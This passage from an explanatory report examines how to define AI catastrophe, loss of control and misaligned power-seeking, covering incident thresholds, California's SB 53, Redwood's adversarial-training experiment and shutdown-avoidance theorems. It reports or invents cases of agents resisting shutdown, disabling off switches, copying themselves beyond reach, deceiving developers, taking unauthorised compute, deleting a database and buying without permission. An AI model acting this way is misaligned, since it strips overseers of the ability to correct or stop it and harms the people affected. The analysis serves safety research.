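The main advantage of a low threshold is that people can observe the events it covers and learn from them. Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when a fairly weak system seeks power and people catch and correct it. He thinks such cases are important evidence about how well training methods work, and that it is better for them to happen early, while there is still time to respond.

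OpenAI itself has learned from an event far below its own threshold for catastrophic harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes how one of the company's models attacked the software platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. The harm was far less than thousands of deaths, but OpenAI paused some of its work, isolated its systems more strictly and began to revise the Preparedness Framework.

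However, Carlsmith doubts that warning shots will be enough. Developers may correct the behaviour they saw without correcting the objective behind it. If they penalise a system for lying, for instance, it may learn to avoid only the lies that they would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting when people will catch them, so the number of small incidents could fall while the danger grows, and anyone relying on that count could mistake the fall for good news. Some developers may also continue despite the warnings. He compares this to climate change, where scientists made the first calculations of the greenhouse effect in 1896 and the problem is still getting worse.

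The main argument for a high threshold is that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, which is the reason OpenAI gives for its own. Societies recover from industrial accidents that cost $1 billion and improve their rules, but nobody can learn from extinction afterwards, so people have to prepare for it without a previous case. The Preparedness Framework likewise notes that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

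A high threshold gives researchers very little data, so they have to rely on predictions about what a model could do. A company can also always say that an actual incident fell short of the threshold. A low threshold produces more data, but much of it may be irrelevant to the worst outcomes. Researchers can learn little about the risk of a takeover from a fire that started with a misread sensor, but much more from an equally damaging fire that happened because an agent evaded a command to stop.

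It therefore makes sense to use a high threshold for choosing which dangers to work on and a low one for deciding which events to report, and to record each event's cause as well as its size. A definition should also always state its threshold as a number, because "catastrophic" alone could mean anything from a $1 billion fire to the end of civilisation.

### Harm that happened and harm that could have happened

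A severity line can apply to actual harm or to expected harm, which is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. The two measures can rank the same events in opposite orders, especially when some of them are near misses. Suppose that the electricity failure was a freak accident with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and compare it with two invented near misses:

| Event | Actual deaths | Chance of the deaths beforehand | Deaths if it went wrong | Expected deaths |
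|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity failure | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 |
| An agent sets a wrong dose at a water plant, and a passing engineer notices | 0 | 90% | 20 | 18 |
| An agent orders the parts for a dangerous virus, and a clerk cancels the order | 0 | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The electricity failure is the worst event by actual harm, and the two near misses tie at zero. The virus order is the worst when events are ranked by expected harm, and the electricity failure comes last. Actual harm depends partly on luck, so a near miss that might have killed 20 people gets the same score as one that might have killed 100,000.

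Expected harm does distinguish them, but it depends on estimated probabilities. If the chance of the virus killing 100,000 people was really 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths falls to 10, and the water plant becomes the more serious near miss. Probability estimates for something that has never happened can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and a developer has an interest in choosing the lower estimate.

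Companies already use both approaches. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and separately that the company's safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm. Even if the safeguards would probably work, a small chance of an enormous disaster could leave expected harm high.

SB 53 uses possible harm in one place and actual harm in another. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that might happen, though the test is whether the risk is "material", with no multiplying of probability by severity. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and most types of incident count only if harm occurs. A model escaping control, for example, counts only if it causes at least one death or injury, a far lower threshold than the 50 people in the definition of catastrophic risk.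 The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this kind of narrowing, to incidents that "actually result in harm", among the changes legislators made in response to the bill's opponents.

A developer must report one kind of incident even if nobody is injured. This is when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke it. The agent that quietly acquired spare computing power would qualify only if it had deceived its developer in this way. If it had taken the computing power without hiding anything, and hurt nobody, its developer would not have to tell the state.

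## Judging whether the harm can be undone

California's law measures how much harm an incident does, but not whether people can repair it. In the invented electricity failure, the utility can replace its transformers and the factories can rebuild, so most of the $2 billion loss is temporary. The agent that acquired spare computing power did no damage. But if it has also copied itself onto machines that its developer can't find, the developer can no longer be sure of switching it off, and may never be. Researchers who define catastrophe by irreversibility would then worry more about the agent than about the electricity failure.

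Engineers usually make technology safe by finding faults and fixing them. This works even for very expensive faults, as long as people still have the means to fix them afterwards, but it doesn't work for a fault that takes those means away. For this reason, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on power-seeking systems. It describes a system that resists correction as "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is only unpredictable.

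Almost every serious harm is irreversible in some respect. For example, the thirty people who died in the electricity failure can't be brought back. A definition based on irreversibility therefore has to state what people must still be able to restore. For alignment researchers, this is usually the ability to correct or switch off the AI systems.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano instead defines the situations in which developers can correct errors in time. In his formal version, an AI system makes T decisions, receiving an input (x₁, x₂, …, x_T) and producing an output (y₁, y₂, …, y_T) for each. Two further numbers measure how dangerous the situation is.

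- ρ (rho) is a limit on how much any one decision can matter. To measure this for decision number t, imagine that the system produces some output y and then behaves as a perfectly aligned system would in every later decision. Uₜ(y) is the expected value of the future in that case. For any two possible outputs y and y′, the difference Uₜ(y) − Uₜ(y′) is never more than ρ.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. By the time the system makes decision t + k, its developers have been able to train it on everything up to decision t.

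ρ depends on whether a mistake can be undone, because the definition assumes good behaviour from the next decision onwards. If later decisions can repair the mistake, ρ is small. But if a mistake lets a system seize control of its own training, good behaviour afterwards can't make up for it, so ρ is large.

The goal is to lose at most a constant multiple of ρk√T over T decisions, compared with what an aligned system would have achieved. A system that made the worst possible choice every time could lose as much as ρT, but one that keeps learning from its mistakes makes fewer of them. The formula therefore uses the square root of T, because the total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

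Suppose that everything at stake has a total value of 1, that the system makes a million decisions, and that retraining takes 100 decisions to catch up. The square root of a million is 1,000. Ignoring the constant, the results for two values of ρ are:

| | ρ = one millionth | ρ = one hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Most that can go wrong before retraining (ρk) | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Target loss (ρk√T) | 0.1 | 1,000 |

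In the first case, a system that meets the target loses at most a tenth of the total value. In the second, the target permits a loss of 1,000 times the total value, so meeting it guarantees nothing. Changing the number of decisions wouldn't help, because the first 100 could destroy everything before any retraining took effect.

Christiano also sketches why the target might be achievable. The total loss is how much less the system's outputs were worth than an aligned system's would have been, summed over all decisions. If developers could calculate the value of both systems' outputs exactly, they could train the system directly to reduce the difference. The total loss would then provably grow only with √T for convex problems, a simple class of training problems. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano expects a similar result there on informal grounds. He accepts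 that nobody can calculate the values exactly, because the best decision often depends on facts that people won't learn for years.

The setting requires that the world's AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or seize resources from humans, which excludes the scenarios that many people fear most. Christiano leaves those dangers to the catastrophic half of alignment, which he finds harder to formulate.

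He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to disaster. He imagines a world where safeguards force any big change to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things can still get steadily worse without anyone recognising a single step as a mistake. The first column of the table shows how this could happen. A million decisions that each lose a millionth of the total value lose all of it. Retraining prevents this only if the developers can tell that the decisions are bad. "Low-stakes" therefore describes how much time people have to correct a system, not whether the system is safe.

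### Redwood's stand-in for a catastrophe

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make the catastrophic half testable, in a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) define a high-stakes setting by a measure of how well a system does its ordinary job and a kind of failure that it must never commit. They assume that people can recognise this failure when they see it, but can't feasibly check every output once the system is in use.

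"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" used a deliberately harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one, in which no character was supposed to be injured. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely each sentence was to contain an injury and blocked it if the score was too high. A sentence counted as a "catastrophe" if it contained an injury and the classifier let it through.

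The labellers had to mark a sentence as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted.

More than 100 people labelled the examples, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers treated "unsure" as "yes" in training the classifier. For the final test, two people labelled each example and a third settled any disagreement. The definition was harder to apply to the borderline cases that an attacker would look for. The first two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the examples people had written to fool the classifier, but on only 0.39% of ordinary examples. Much of the agreement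 on ordinary examples would be expected by chance, because only 2.4% of them contained an injury.

The researchers then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and adding them to its training data. Contractors first wrote these inputs by hand. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

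Contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a new failure in the original classifier with the tool and 20 minutes without it. After all three rounds of training, they needed 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. But the training made no measurable difference on ordinary examples. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences, and the three later versions missed 2 or 3. All four did well mainly because the researchers could set a very strict cut-off, which blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences but hardly affected the quality of the stories.

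Ziegler and colleagues estimate that the original system would let an injury through in about 3 of every 100,000 sentences. Even at this low rate, a system that produced 100 million sentences would fail about 3,000 times. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on few misses.

The team later decided that its first public account had been too positive. After the paper was published, one researcher used the rewriting tool for about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to let it through. The team concluded that it had fallen well short of its aim, but it didn't take this as proof that adversarial training fails, because its own choices might explain the result. For instance, it had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline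 injuries, and the classifier had little chance to learn from the worst ones.

The team also came to think it had chosen the wrong kind of failure. A classifier could let an injury through because it didn't understand the sentence, which shows a lack of skill rather than misalignment. The catastrophes that most worried the researchers require skill, for example to break into a data centre and feed its operators false information. They suggested counting only vividly described injuries and testing the model that writes the sentences. A weak model would then rarely fail, and a model that did fail would probably understand enough to have avoided the failure.

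The experiment is now dated, and its classifiers had 304 million weights, so its results don't show how reliable current systems are. Its method is still useful for writing a definition, because it shows that researchers can test for "never, even once" if they name a specific event and people can recognise it. But a fictional bruise is neither a large harm nor an irreversible one, so the experiment doesn't help us decide which real events belong on the list.

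### Severity and persistence

In their 2025 report for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues try to decide which events belong on the list by sorting descriptions of loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

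How long a failure persists is different from whether its harm can be undone. If an agent deletes a hospital's only copy of its patient records, staff might stop the agent within a minute and still never recover the records.

The team reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean by loss of control, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Four of these end in human extinction. The others involve engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure, war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and human manipulation. The team left out gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over society, because its effects are too uncertain.

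The team used the 12 scenarios to propose three classes:

| Class | What it covers | Economic damage | Score out of 100 | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | Below 62 | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the two limits | 62 to just under 100 | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | $550 trillion | 100 | 4 |

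Stix and colleagues took the lower limit from a 2011 U.S. government assessment of national risks and adjusted it for inflation. The assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Its limit for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million, so using that figure would have put the boundary far lower.

They place two present-day incidents in the deviation class: a coding system wiped a company's database, and OpenAI's agent Operator, asked to find the cheapest option for a purchase, bought the item without asking the user. They don't count either as loss of control, partly because none of the 12 scenarios caused less damage than the lower limit. This is reasonable evidence of how researchers use the term but weak evidence about where the danger starts, because people who write about AI disasters tend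 to choose large ones, and the team could plot only those whose damage had a price.

Measuring severity in money is partly justified, because a power cut or a pandemic usually costs more when it affects more people, and costs are easier to estimate than suffering. But costs also depend on how rich the victims are, so the same number of deaths can produce a smaller figure in a poorer country. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and suggest that future researchers could use effects on health or wellbeing instead.

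Money measures persistence less well than it measures severity. The team argues that harm which takes longer to stop usually costs more, as with long blackouts and recessions. But the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so the team used the same dollar figure for both dimensions. Every scenario therefore gets the same score for severity and persistence. This assumes that severe events are also persistent, so the graph can't be used as evidence that they are.

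The electricity failure scores 63 on both axes because it causes $2 billion of damage, even if engineers stop the agent within ten minutes. An agent that has copied itself beyond its developer's reach, but has done no damage so far, would score close to 0 on both. Anyone interested in irreversibility would want the escaped agent near the top of the persistence axis.

The scores themselves are also arbitrary, as Stix and colleagues state openly. They set $1 at 0 and $550 trillion at 100, and use a logarithmic scale between them:

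score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in damage adds just under 7 points. A $1 trillion disaster scores 81, which looks close to extinction at 100, although the damage is 550 times smaller. If the scale started at $1 million instead of $1, the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control would be at 36 instead of 62. The scenarios would stay in the same order, so readers can use the graph to rank them by cost, but the distances between them depend on where the scale starts.

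Putting a price on extinction also blurs the distinction between bounded and strict loss of control. At $550 trillion, extinction counts the same as 550 disasters of $1 trillion each, although a society could recover from each of them. The descriptions of the three classes preserve the difference between recoverable and unrecoverable harm better than the dollar figures do.

### Whether people can regain control

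The most widely used definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be hard to reverse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The quoted definition doesn't mention whether humans can regain that ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

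The change from 2025 to 2026 affects which events qualify. "No clear path" depends on what people know at the time, while "extremely costly" depends on what recovery would take. The following invented cases show the difference:

| Event | EU Code of Practice | 2025 *International AI Safety Report* | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent ignores an instruction and deletes a database, and staff switch it off at once | Yes, read literally | No | No |
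| A system spreads through a country's data centres, and engineers know that closing them all for a month would remove it | Yes | Arguably not, because the path is clear | Yes |
| A system locks out its developer, and nobody knows how to stop it until an engineer finds a cheap fix the next day | Yes | Yes, until she finds it | No |
| A system runs permanently beyond anyone's reach | Yes | Yes | Yes |

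The wide reading of the Code in the first row may not be what its drafters intended. Stix and colleagues point out that the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and a deleted database is very unlikely to have one. They also found the 2025 report unclear about whether it covers cases where recovery is possible but very expensive. The 2026 wording includes these cases but doesn't put a number on "extremely costly", so two people could still disagree about whether an expensive recovery qualifies.

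*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the older wording, "no clear path to regaining control", so anyone who cites a standard definition of loss of control needs to say which one.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains why it matters whether recovery is costly or impossible. If it is costly, governments need a plan to contain the system, remove it and repair the damage. Containment could itself be disastrous, since in the worst cases it might mean shutting down the power supply. If recovery is impossible, a response plan is useless and only preparing beforehand can help. Gruetzemacher adds that impossible recovery need not mean extinction or even catastrophe, because people might survive with permanently much less influence over their future, or with a future that is merely worse than it could have been.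 Severity therefore has to be tested separately from irreversibility.

Preparation can also affect whether recovery is possible. Gruetzemacher argues that measures such as physical switches that let people quickly shut down energy infrastructure could make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though extremely costly. A well-prepared country could then recover from AI behaviour that would do irreversible harm elsewhere. Because reversibility depends partly on the society around the AI system, an evaluator can't determine it by testing only the model.

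All these definitions also rely on the word "control", which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says writers often leave undefined. It argues that enough disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no AI system gains it. Suppose that the utility's agent damages the electricity network so badly that the operators can no longer run it, even after they switch the agent off. They have lost control of the network but not of the agent. The 2026 definition covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, so it excludes this case, although the blackout could be just as hard to reverse.

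Views also differ on whether loss of control is itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues describe the more common view that it is a dangerous condition that may lead to harm, and an alternative view that it is bad regardless of what follows. When the agent copies itself out of reach, that is a warning sign under the first view and already a failure under the second. A regulator who counts only realised damage would have to wait, possibly until it was too late to act.

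A workable definition should therefore have separate criteria for whether people can stop the system, halt the damage already under way, and restore what was lost. Each criterion should limit the money and time allowed, because almost anything is recoverable with enough of both.

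## Defining and measuring power-seeking

Harm is especially hard to undo when the system causing it works against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to avoid the clean-up crew. A system that doesn't seek power can still do great harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't fight to keep that power when people intervene. For this reason, Carlsmith sees power-seeking as the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to an existential catastrophe.

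A definition of failure that includes power-seeking has to specify which acts count as power-seeking. This is difficult because nearly every useful agent acquires something as it works.

### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways its designers didn't intend, arising from problems with its objectives.

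A system counts as power-seeking only if it makes an active effort to gain or keep power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns. During certain storms, a fault in its objectives makes it supply only town A. This behavior is misaligned and could badly hurt town B, but it isn't power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out how to get more electricity to town A, or if it resisted engineers who tried to disconnect it.

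The effort must also be aimed at power, which he describes as something that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. His examples of power-seeking include acquiring money or computing power, making backup copies, and manipulating politics. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and notes that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations. Keeping power also counts, so a system that resists retraining can qualify even if it acquires nothing new.

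The third condition is that the designers didn't intend the power-seeking. Carlsmith leaves "intended" vague, but assumes that lying, stealing and resisting a proper shutdown are generally unintended. He also counts power-seeking as unintended when a developer expects it and deploys the system anyway, though he admits he has no principled reason for drawing the line there. This is a sensible choice for a regulator, because otherwise a developer could escape the definition by predicting the behaviour.

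The last condition concerns the system's objectives. An agent that misreads a request for 10 servers and rents 100 gains computing power nobody wanted it to have, but it does so by mistake.

Ordinary acquisition of resources fails the third condition. An agent that rents servers within its budget to finish an analysis is actively gaining power, and its owner wants it to. Carlsmith notes that systems with sound objectives also have incentives to seek some kinds of power, and that their objectives can specify which kinds are acceptable. The following invented cases show how the conditions work together:

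| What the agent does | Active effort to gain or keep power? | Unintended? | Caused by its objectives? | Misaligned power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents 10 servers within its budget | Yes | No | No fault to explain | No |
| Rents 100 servers after misreading "10" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supplies only town A in a storm | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takes spare computing power that nobody gave it | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it thought it had permission | Probably |
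| Disables its off switch so that it can finish a task | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless its instructions were unclear | Probably |

The definition of misaligned power-seeking sets no minimum scale. Carlsmith mentions a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions. Such behavior can meet the definition without threatening humanity, so a definition of catastrophe still needs a separate test of severity.

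### Three meanings of power

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that people use "power" for three different things:

- Resource control is the ability to direct resources that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. The U.S. president has a great deal of it.
- Goal-robust power is being well placed to achieve your own goal whatever happens. A traveller who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down has more of it than one who can't.
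- Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many different goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal you have.

Levinstein and Rushing expect capable AI systems with goals to seek goal-robust power, since this just means preparing for the unexpected. They are much less sure that it would lead to dangerous control of resources. A system that wanted 100,000 Twitter followers could take over the world and force people to follow it, but it could also attract them by writing very sharp tweets. Its choice would depend on its abilities and the downsides of each plan. They put the probability that an advanced system would seek power in an existentially threatening way at 25%, which they describe as a personal estimate.

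People who fear an AI takeover mostly fear that AI will control resources. The best-known formal measure of power is closer to measuring goal-agnostic power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an AI is dangerous to people.

### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) introduced that measure in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent lives in a simple world with a finite number of states. At each step it takes an action, moves to a state and collects the reward attached to that state. The power of a state s is:

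POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number. R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is in now.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on.
- V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent collects from s onwards if it follows the best possible plan for R.
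- E means the average over many reward functions, drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remaining total to the scale of a single step's reward. Otherwise, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that enters the shutdown state stays there and collects the same reward at every step. The scaling factor makes the total worth one step's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so the shutdown state has a power of 1/2.

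From another state, the hub, the agent can move to any of three other states and stay there permanently. Its best plan is to choose the one with the highest reward. Three random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from lowest to highest, average 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the highest reward averages 3/4, which is the hub's power.

Finally, consider an agent that must choose between shutdown and the hub. If it is very patient, the reward for passing through the hub hardly matters, so it compares the shutdown reward with the best of the three lasting outcomes. It chooses shutdown only if shutdown has the highest of the four rewards. Each of the four is equally likely to be highest, so the agent avoids shutdown for three quarters of reward functions. With nine lasting outcomes instead of three, it would avoid shutdown for nine tenths.

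The hub's power and the share of reward functions for which the agent avoids shutdown are both 3/4 only because the rewards run from 0 to 1. If they ran from 0 to 10, the hub's power would be 7.5, but the agent would still avoid shutdown for three quarters of the reward functions. The agent's patience also matters. If it cared only about the next step, it would compare the shutdown reward with the hub's own reward and choose shutdown for half of the reward functions.

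An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be the best one. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second route is the best choice for two thirds of reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour on the way to most outcomes.

The formula also assumes the agent always finds the best plan, which can overstate its power. For example, one of the plans available to you is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses only the plans an agent actually knows. Under this version, an agent can gain power by learning more about its surroundings.

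### What the theorems prove

The fork example relied on random rewards. The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply more widely because they compare each reward function with its permutations, meaning all the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 3, and the three lasting outcomes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A patient agent would shut down. But only 6 of the 24 ways to assign these rewards to the four states give the 3 to shutdown. The agent would avoid shutdown under the other 18.

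The general result applies when two actions lead to separate parts of the world and the options after the first include a copy of the options after the second. In that case, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second. A related theorem shows that agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend not to end up in any one particular lasting state, such as shutdown.

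Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that never changes, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, the best plan therefore avoids immediate death, even though most of those assignments look nothing like the game's real scoring.

"Tend to" in these results refers to a count of reward function permutations, each with equal weight. The count doesn't measure how likely developers are to produce any of them, and developers normally try to choose a good reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that the theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, while agents in real tasks often can't observe everything and trained systems are rarely optimal. They state explicitly that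 they don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

The step from keeping options open to taking power from people is also unproved. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say nobody yet understands formally when a policy that seeks POWER would disempower other agents.

Turner later put more emphasis on the limits of studying optimal behaviour. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and they extend the results to "retargetable" decision-making procedures, meaning those whose settings can be changed to redirect the agent from one outcome to another. If many more settings direct the agent to outcomes that require staying on than to shutdown, most settings will keep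 it on, even if it plans imperfectly.

### Useful, wanted, or wanted at any price

An agent can find power useful without pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives money as an example. It would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the usefulness of power isn't enough to support the case for an AI catastrophe, which needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

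He reads the theorems as suggesting instead that an agent with dangerous goals would resist shutdown, which matters only if an agent has such goals. An agent whose goal was to save the whales could also avoid shutdown and seek a better position from which to save them.

Thorstad's second objection is that a designer could apparently remove the threat by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, and by the logic of the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Accepting this conclusion means that agents are easy to make safe. One could reply that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that gives up counting states as a way to predict behaviour.

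This is a strong objection to treating the three quarters in our example as a forecast, because the figure depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Dreamland is less convincing as a safety measure, because an agent that wanted something in the outside world would gain nothing from it, however many states it had. The designers would therefore still have to control what the agent wanted.

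His third objection is that counting permutations of an agent's values doesn't show how likely the agent was to have them. Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, he argues, a capable system with reasonably good training doesn't have decent values merely by luck. An earlier paper, Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although we want to know how systems will behave after those people have made their choices.

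Carlsmith's argument relies less on counting. He assumes a system that already has problematic objectives, makes plans, and understands what power could do for it, and he expects it to seek power by default. He treats this as an empirical claim that could be false, for example if training teaches a system never to consider plans that involve unauthorised power. But he thinks it would be delicate to produce a system that understands how useful power is and consistently ignores it.

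He also explains why people often seem uninterested in power. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Whether an agent seeks power therefore depends on what it would have to do to get it, and on what else it values that it would have to give up. Thorstad allows that training can leave flaws in a system's goals, but doubts that the flaws will be large enough to outweigh everything else. He notes that a system that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because they don't model how an agent gets its values.

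### Choices that power can't rank

Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, asks what an agent would probably do if we knew nothing about its desires. Thorstad's 2024 paper summarises Gallow's results as supporting only a few tendencies: preserving options, preserving current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering humans might not preserve the agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

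Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that these negative results assume the agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. The goals of real systems come from particular training data and human choices, so they may not be typical. This weakens Gallow's reassurance and, equally, any alarm based on what most possible goals would favour.

Gallow also warns against defining power so that its usefulness is true by definition. If power means the ability to achieve your ends at no cost, every agent has a reason to want it. Tarsney (2025) tries to give a definition that avoids this problem in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Under this definition, a choice gives an agent more power if it leaves a wider range of lotteries that the agent could still bring about. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

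Tarsney considers an agent about whose goals we know nothing, and compares two options in three ways:

- If option A offers every lottery that B offers and at least one more, the agent is more likely than not to choose A.
- If A extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Extra money or energy might have roughly this effect.
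- If A includes B's lotteries only after we relabel the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose A as B, but it may not be more likely.

The last result is easiest to see in one of Tarsney's examples, which has three possible outcomes:

| Path | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
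| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down leaves the agent with a choice of two lotteries, so it offers more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and an agent with the opposite preference will go down. If we know nothing about the agent's preferences, the two paths are equally likely. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

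Tarsney's definition supports the idea that survival is useful for most goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. But he accepts that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. Levinstein and Rushing note that becoming president helps with many goals but not with playing professional baseball. In such cases, we often can't say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney thinks the prediction that agents will seek power becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since it would then give up very little by taking it.

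### What training leaves open

Developers don't choose a system's goals at random, so a useful theorem has to take training into account. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) attempt this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They cite Turner's warning, in a 2022 essay, that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward. They therefore consider every goal that would have produced the same behaviour during training. For the coin-collecting agent, these include reaching the coin and reaching the place where the coin always lay.

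Training doesn't constrain the value of states the agent never visited. Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to extend the shuffling argument. They consider an agent that enters an entirely new situation where it could shut down, and whose goal makes shutdown the best choice. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can revisit repeatedly, a patient agent does better by staying on, because shutdown gives its reward only once in their model. The swap doesn't affect anything the agent did in training.

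If there are n states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For three such states, the fraction is again three quarters.

The result depends on six simplifying assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- It is equally likely to learn any goal that fits the training.
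- The world has a finite number of states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The agent is patient.
- It can't get from the new situation back to any state that it visited in training.

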